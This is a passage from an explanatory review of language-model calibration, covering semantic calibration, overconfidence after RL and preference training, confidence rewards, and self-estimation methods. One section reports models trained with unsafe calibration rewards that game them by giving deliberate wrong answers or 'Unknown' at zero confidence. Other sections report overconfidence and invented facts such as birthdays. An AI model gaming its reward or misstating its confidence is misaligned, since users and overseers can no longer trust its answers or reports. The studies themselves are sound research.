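In the Handel example, a reply that begins with "Halle" is certain to give the top answer, so $g_i$ is 1. For "Leipzig" it is 0. If the reply begins with "He", both cities are still possible and $g_i$ stays at 0.7. After rescaling, the correction multiplies the probability of "Halle" as the first token by 0.86 and that of "Leipzig" by 1.33, and leaves "He" unchanged. To do this, the network has to estimate how likely each possible beginning is to lead to the top answer.

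Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make the correction if it has access to these chances. They do not prove that training would find the correction, so the full argument from pretraining to semantic calibration is a conjecture that has to be supported by experiments.

The testable form of the conjecture is that a base model will be semantically calibrated on familiar kinds of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. This prediction doesn't depend on which answer is right, so researchers can check the condition without an answer key. Because the conjecture covers only familiar kinds of questions, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that differs from the pretraining data in a way that matters for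 calibration.

They derive three predictions:

1. Base models that answer directly should be semantically calibrated, whether they reply with a word or a full sentence.
2. Post-training with rewards or preferences can break this calibration, because it doesn't minimise a proper loss.
3. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can break it even in base models. On a hard maths problem, the model can't tell where its reasoning will lead before it has done the reasoning.

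### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two datasets of maths problems (school-level GSM8K and mainly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples in the desired answer style, which was a short phrase, a sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought.

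For each question, they sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1. Depending on the task, a simple program or another language model extracted and grouped the answers. They then measured calibration with SmoothECE, fixing the width of its bell-shaped kernel at 0.05 to make the results comparable with ordinary ECE.

Nearly all of the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Phrasing made little difference, as expected if models are calibrated over answers rather than their wording. Size also made little difference, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. More accurate models did not have lower calibration error. A small model can be calibrated despite often getting trivia wrong because its answers vary correspondingly. Next-token calibration improved slightly with size in Qwen2.5, where Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the top token's ECE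 was about 0.8 percentage points lower in the largest model than in the smallest.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. To narrow down the cause, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | Further training after pretraining | Proper loss? | Semantic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | Yes | Good |
| Zephyr, supervised | Example responses, with cross-entropy | Yes | Fairly good |
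| Zephyr, preference-trained | The same, then pairs of better and worse responses | No | Clearly worse |

The preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Its loss doesn't reward matching the frequency of right answers. The comparison involves a single line of models, so it can't show that every kind of preference training harms calibration, but it is evidence against the simpler explanation that any fine-tuning into an assistant ruins it. It also supports a stronger form of Zhou and colleagues' claim that self-estimates depend on the learning technique. The two Zephyr models have the same architecture and produce the same kind of probabilities, but the same method of reading confidence from those probabilities works much better for one model than for the other.

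### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models that reasoned step by step were badly underconfident on both maths datasets, although the same models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately. Suppose that 30 of 50 chains of thought arrive at 42, the right answer, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to many different numbers. The semantic confidence in 42 is then 60%. But different slips rarely lead to the same number, so the most common answer is right far more than 60% of the time. On GSM8K, it was almost always right.

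A correction would have to make every chain of reasoning that leads to 42 more likely, starting with its first token. Before the reasoning begins, the model can't predict which number most of its chains will reach, so the conjecture implies that this correction is hard to learn. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

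Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style of reply, they trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. It learned to output a final answer immediately, even when the original model wrote a chain of thought first, and to give each answer as often as the original model did. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the original model's on 2,000 held-out questions.

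The original model was well calibrated where the adapter succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Because there were only 15 combinations, from one model family on one dataset, much of this correlation could reflect some other difference between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model is more informative, because it answered without chain-of-thought and was still miscalibrated in exactly the case where the adapter had trouble.

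The adapters are also relevant to Zhou and colleagues' objection that a system has to run before it can yield a self-estimate. For direct answers, an adapted model can estimate how its replies would be distributed without generating 50 of them, but this saves little because direct answers take little compute. The adapters did badly on long chains of reasoning, where an early estimate would save much more.

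### Replications and conflicting results

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the second prediction. It compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in a chat template, which formats it as a conversation, added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

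A larger study by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, seems to contradict both the second and the third prediction. They collected 685,000 long replies to science and maths questions from up to 20 models. They tested answer agreement only on instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which Nakkiran and colleagues had no reason to expect to be calibrated. Yet the share of ten sampled replies that agreed on an answer was a well-calibrated estimate of the probability of success, even on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, where replies averaged about 2,400 tokens.

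Strictly speaking, the results are compatible, because the predictions are only that post-training and reasoning *can* break calibration. The conjecture gives a sufficient condition for calibration, so a model may be calibrated for other reasons. The two groups also measured different things. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. Such judgments are easier to agree on than free-form numbers.

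One of Müller and colleagues' main summaries is the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, which can be perfect even when a model is badly calibrated. If answers with a confidence of 50%, 60% and 70% are right 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, the correlation is 1 but the model is underconfident in every bin. Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence on GSM8K, a dataset that both groups used. However, Müller and colleagues also judged their calibration plots to be well aligned, so the correlation probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Settling it would require applying both scoring methods to the same replies.

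In the same study, when the tuned models had to name the letter of an option, many put nearly all of their token probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Repeated sampling still revealed their uncertainty, perhaps because separate replies can reason differently before giving a letter. However, if a model makes the same mistake every time, its replies will agree and sampling won't reveal the error.

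Semantic confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. If a model assigns three one-word answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 91% without making it any more likely to be right. The cross-entropy argument applies only at a temperature of 1, because those are the probabilities that pretraining optimised. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) compared many measures of semantic confidence in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* and found that fixed-temperature rules of thumb performed systematically badly. They recommend fitting the temperature instead, which again requires held-out results.

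Some researchers use the base model's calibration to correct its post-trained version. They use the probability that the base model assigns to the post-trained model's answer as the confidence in that answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that this may fail for reasoning models. Their long chains of thought can be very unlike the base model's training data, and they can be far more capable than the base model, so its probabilities may no longer reflect whether their answers are right.

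## What does reinforcement learning do to calibration?

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a maths problem, with a 60%, 25% and 15% chance of being right. If it gives each answer as often as that answer is right, it will be right 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 44.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If $\pi_k$ is the probability of giving answer $k$ and $p_k$ is its chance of being right, the expected reward is

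$$\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the model gets the most reward by giving the first answer every time. Its accuracy rises to 60%, but all of its replies now agree, so measuring confidence by agreement or token probabilities gives 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy would never favour this, because the loss is infinite whenever an answer with zero probability turns out to be right.

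Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, approaches this extreme in small steps. It samples a group of replies to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If five of eight replies are right, each right reply gets +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The algorithm then makes replies with positive values more likely and the others less likely, and it stops changing their probabilities only when all eight get the same reward. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model called it certain or a guess.

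In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a single question with a fixed right answer. Unless the training also favours variety, a model can reach the highest expected reward by putting all its probability on one right response. A mixture of several right responses earns just as much, so their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong. The harm comes on new questions, because a model that has become almost certain on a training question will also be almost certain on similar ones, where the same answer may be wrong.

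### Before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented the loss of calibration early. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D had an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. GPT-4's post-training combined example responses with reinforcement learning from human preferences, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three related models suggests that it was the preference stage.

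More recent experiments isolate the effect of training on correctness alone. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) measure models' stated confidence before and after such training, both on the kind of question used in training and on unfamiliar kinds. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Model and training questions | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
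|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Damani and colleagues) | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 41.2% → 56.9% | 0.54 → 0.40 | 43.5% → 47.6% | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
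| Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, maths (Lee and Lee) | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

In every row, ECE fell on familiar questions and rose on unfamiliar ones. The models were already very overconfident when they had to state a number. On familiar questions, their accuracy rose closer to their stated confidence, which was still far too high. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy rose little or even fell.

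Stated confidence can become uninformative after training, as the first row shows. The trained model had an accuracy of 63%, an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 each, and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths. Accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but the error measured only in bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also report that average confidence rose from 88% to more than 98%. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the trained model was right 42.5% of the time, so an average confidence of 98% would imply an ECE of at least 0.555. They report an ECE of 0.370, which suggests that they didn't measure confidence the same way for both figures.

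Reinforcement learning can even worsen the calibration of a separate probe on the model's activations. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained such a probe alongside a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe's overall ECE on maths was 0.130 with GRPO and 0.101 without it. With GRPO, the probe was more overconfident on the hard AIME problems and more underconfident on the easier MATH-500 problems.

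Some commercial reasoning models do much better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right for five of them, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A model can have a high correlation and still be overconfident, and the two groups differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning. Still, stated confidence can evidently be useful after a model is trained for reasoning.

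### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it depends on the stated confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% receives -0.81. A wrong answer at 0% confidence receives 0. One worry is that the model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it.

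It has no reason to do so. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right. In the opening example, the expected reward for the 60% answer is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. The highest expected reward is 0.0625 for the 25% answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

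Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here. If the reward is $1+\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, an honest model expects

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0, so the model does better by giving that answer instead. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the score.

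For the main experiment, they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs supplied with each HotpotQA question, so that some questions were much harder than others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions. As an external predictor, they trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read the correctness-trained model's answers and predict whether each was right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
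|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with external predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and was slightly better than the external predictor, without needing a second large model. On maths, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the external predictor was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR again had a small advantage on unfamiliar questions, but its ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets is still poor. For some questions in those datasets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

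The correctness-trained model retained some information about its mistakes. On HotpotQA, its token probabilities for the answer had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, but their ECE was 0.36. A post-hoc mapping could presumably have removed most of this calibration error on familiar questions. On the other datasets, the token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.60.

RLCR improved calibration mainly through its reward rather than through the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it was made to skip the analysis, and it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

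### Rewards that favour wrong answers

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) identifies which rewards encourage deliberate mistakes. A right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one earns $g(c)$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. For the pair to be safe, honest confidence must be the best choice, and an honest model's expected reward must rise with its chance $p$ of being right. The second condition fails if the calibration term is too strong. For example, doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR changes the honest model's expected reward from $p^2$ to $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%.

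They then trained small language models with these rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two random paragraphs removed from each question.

| Reward | When a surely wrong answer earns more | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
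| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Below a 50% chance | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | Below a 65% chance | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty or log loss alone | Always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses in accuracy follow the theory closely. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Late in training, models with unsafe rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

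The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole, though. On the maths dataset DeepMath-103K, both the doubled Brier penalty and the log-loss reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, another maths dataset, the same two rewards reduced accuracy by at most about six percentage points, even though many of the questions were hard enough to make deliberate mistakes worthwhile. A safe reward can also reduce accuracy. One pair that met all the conditions lowered it from 53% to 33% on easy DeepMath questions.

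Scaling down log loss can stop it from rewarding deliberate mistakes. When Tan and colleagues divided the log-loss term by about 5.3, such mistakes increased the reward only at confidences below about 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of models rewarded only for correctness. Rewards that avoid this problem differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence compared with underconfidence. In most of the experiments, models trained with a heavier penalty on overconfidence ended up less confident.

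### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Damani and colleagues proved that the same answer and confidence can be best for both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues proved that the gradients for the two goals conflict in an overconfident model, which means that a small change to the model's weights in the direction that improves one goal fastest makes the other worse.

Suppose that half of a model's replies to a problem state 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, while the other half state 75% and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 85% and accuracy is 50%. The model can reduce its overconfidence by stating lower numbers after the same answers, which doesn't affect accuracy, or by producing more replies of the second kind, which lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues assume, as in this example, that the more confident replies to a question are more often right. Under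 that assumption, a step that reduces overconfidence by making confident replies less likely also makes right answers less likely.

The two proofs are compatible. Damani and colleagues describe the best possible endpoint, and Ma and colleagues describe the direction of training while the model is still overconfident. The conflict between accuracy and calibration disappears once average confidence equals accuracy. A model could therefore lose some accuracy and recover it later, but with a short training run or a small network it may never do so.

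Experiments disagree more about the size of the loss than about its existence. These are the results of replacing the correctness reward with RLCR, on the kind of question used in training:

| Study and model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
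| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, maths | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, maths | 62.1% → 61.0% | 0.13 (probe) → 0.19 (stated) |

The Llama model lost more than seven points, and the others lost about two or less. The last row doesn't test calibration fairly, because it compares a probe with stated confidence. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger loss, from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME24, but that is only about two problems out of 30. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR was slightly more accurate than GRPO when both had to state a confidence.

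Their losses were mostly on hard benchmarks, possibly because of the reward formula. At a given stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. At 5% confidence, that is only 0.10, about as much as the model gains on a wrong answer by stating 0% instead of 30%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but differences in stated confidence can still affect the reward more than correctness does.

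To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues trained the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward changes only those after it. Accuracy over the five maths benchmarks was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128. When they removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison with RLCR, because RLCR also uses a different confidence reward.

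The confidence reward used by Ma and colleagues is not a proper scoring rule. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which combines the correctness of the reply with the success rate across all eight replies to the question. If the two are weighted equally and the success rate is 60%, the target is 80% for a right reply and 30% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which replies are right then does best by stating 80% every time, even though only 60% are right. The good results show that an improper reward can work in practice, but the proof given for the method assumes a proper one.

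Other researchers have changed the reward. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the Brier penalty and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, with no weight consistently improving both. They instead stop the model at several points in its reasoning, sample answers from each point, and reward the model if the probe's confidence is higher at points that usually lead to right answers. With this reward, accuracy was 61.8% and the probe's ECE was 0.091. Lee and Lee ask the model for a second confidence within its reasoning and penalise that confidence when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the accuracy that the Llama model had lost and lowered its ECE from 0.29 to 0.25.

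The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on which confidences the model states beforehand. If every sampled reply states 95%, the algorithm has no reply stating 60% to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first fine-tuning the model to state a wider range of confidences, with targets based on its own sampled answers. This improved calibration and discrimination with several confidence rewards.

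### Why calibrated models invent facts

Calibration doesn't stop a language model from making things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, where a model can learn a birthday only by seeing it, because birthdays follow no pattern. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will then be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A base model that matches the frequencies of human text will state birthdays for these people as often as the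 text does, but it has to guess the dates, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong.

With $s$ for the share of training examples that are the only one about their fact, $N$ for the number of examples and $E$ for the number of wrong answers each question allows, they prove that with 99% probability

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration that takes the statements to which the model assigns relatively high probability and compares their total probability under the model and in the text. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 0, the error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large, because people often state birthdays. Errors of this kind are therefore inevitable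 only for a model that has to imitate the text.

This is compatible with semantic calibration. A base model that doesn't know a birthday can assign a suitably low probability to each of many dates. Someone who samples 50 replies will see that they disagree, but a user who asks once gets a single date with no warning that the model is unsure.

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models both know 60 of 100 answers. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64, but makes 36 false statements. Developers who choose models by such scores will prefer the second.

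They propose deducting $L$ points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for abstaining. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if

$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses would score −44, and the one that abstains would still score 60.

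The engineer with the login patch needs a penalty of 9. Accepting a working patch saves her the half-hour check, while accepting a faulty one takes five hours of her time instead of half an hour, a net loss of four and a half hours, or nine times the saving. For someone else, a wrong answer may be almost harmless. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the penalty and the threshold, so that the model can adjust. If the threshold is hidden, a model that guesses often will do better under a light penalty and a cautious one under a heavy penalty. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its chance of being right is above it. They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the main tests still favoured guessing.

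Tan and colleagues show that this proposal and RLCR are closely related. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold $t$ at random, with density $2(1-t)$, so that low thresholds are more common than high ones. The model states its confidence $c$ in advance, and its answer counts only if $c$ exceeds the threshold. Its average scores for a right and a wrong answer are

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-c)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2$$

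These are the rewards RLCR uses. Other ways of drawing the threshold give other safe rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to the scores for right and wrong answers.

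## How well do language models judge their own answers?

When a language model answers that Handel was born in Halle, there are several ways to use the same model to estimate the probability that the answer is right, and they can give very different numbers. They also differ in how much computation and what access to the model they require. Access matters because most users see only the text that a hosted model returns.

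### Reading a probability or asking for one

The cheapest self-estimate is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. It works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the user reads off the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability usually goes to tokens that aren't options at all, such as "The", so researchers rescale over the set $T$ of option letters:

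$$P_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in T}p_j}$$

If A, B, C and D have 60%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the confidence in A is 60/80, or 75%.

Token probabilities stop being a useful measure of confidence when the model reasons before it answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael and colleagues had planned to test token probabilities against correctness. But once the reasoning has named option C as the answer, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the reasoning was. They also got no usable token probabilities for o3 or the DeepSeek models, and for GPT-4o they got only those of the top five tokens.

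In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic proposed two other methods. In one, called P(True), the model answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The estimate is the probability of the token "True". Unlike the probability of a free-form answer, this number isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

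P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. To train it, researchers sample many answers to each question in a large training set and calculate the share that are right. They then train an extra output on the model to predict that share. If 7 of 10 sampled answers were right, the target is 70%. P(IK) partly addresses Zhou and colleagues' objection that a system must run before it can yield a self-estimate, because the model only has to read the question. But it requires access to the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers, much like the probes that other researchers train on internal activations. In the original tests, P(IK) generalized only partly to new kinds of questions and was poorly calibrated on them.

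Verbalised confidence is the simplest method to use. The user asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase from a fixed list. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigned them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Models often state round numbers. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61% of those from reasoning models and fewer than 1% of token probabilities. A user can't rank answers that have the same confidence after rounding.

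### Ten answers to one question

The remaining methods measure how much repeated answers agree. Suppose the model answers the Handel question ten times. It answers "Halle" three times, "Leipzig" twice, and "He was born in Halle", "Halle, Germany", "Handel's birthplace was Halle", "In Leipzig" and "London" once each.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting invented answers in 2024, puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other, and a language model can make that judgement. Here the groups have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $s_k$ for the share of group $k$,

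$$-\sum_k s_k\ln s_k=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)=0.90$$

The entropy after grouping is 0 if all ten replies mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. Without grouping, the entropy of these ten strings would be 1.83. A model that gave the same right answer in ten different wordings would then score 2.30 and look completely unsure.

Semantic confidence, the share of replies that give the most common answer, is simpler and is 60% here. Entropy also depends on how the other four replies are spread. It would be 0.67 if all four said Leipzig and 1.23 if they named four different cities. Entropy isn't a probability, so a user can rank answers by it immediately but needs held-out results to convert 0.90 into a chance of being right.

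| Self-estimate | Access needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | One, the answer itself |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Two: the answer and a one-token judgement |
| P(IK) | Weights, plus questions with known answers for training | One reading of the question, with no answer |
| Verbalised confidence | Text only | One, or two if the user asks afterwards |
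| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only | About ten answers, plus comparisons of their meaning |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared four of these estimates on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the ECEs for the larger post-trained model of each family, prompted in the usual chat format:

| Model | Letter probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
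|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The stated percentages scored very poorly on an unusual test. The models had to rate all four options, so three quarters of the answers they judged were wrong. Letter probabilities also have an advantage in this test because they sum to 100% across the options, while the other methods rate each option separately. When Michael and colleagues assessed only the chosen answers of GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence and token probabilities had similar ECEs, and stated confidence was usually slightly better.

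### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence. Five were reasoning models and six were chat models. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine percentage points. That average hides large differences in both directions, as these four models show (accuracy first, then average confidence):

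| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT | 36% / 86% | 45% / 71% | 97% / 82% | 97% / 98% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% / 93% | 84% / 92% | 86% / 83% | 85% / 99% |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 97% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% | 98% / 95% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 93% / 79% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 76% | 99% / 93% |

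GPT-4o was more confident on the logic puzzles, most of which it got wrong, than on the reading questions, nearly all of which it got right. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. o3's average confidence stayed between 76% and 83% on all four sets. Only 86 puzzle questions remained after Michael and colleagues dropped every question that any model had failed to answer in the required format, but gaps of 50 points are far too large to be noise.

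Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. People, too, are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

Different question sets differ in much besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which little else changes. The model learns the sex of an American and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$, a minimum age $a$ and a sex $s$, it is

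$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone aged $a$ reaches age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who has reached it dies at that age. For a guess of 78 with a margin of five years, the sum runs from 73 to 83.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the actual chance was 9.6%. With 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. Reasoning models did far better than chat models, though hardly because they made better guesses:

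| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of being within the margin (best possible: 56.8%) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

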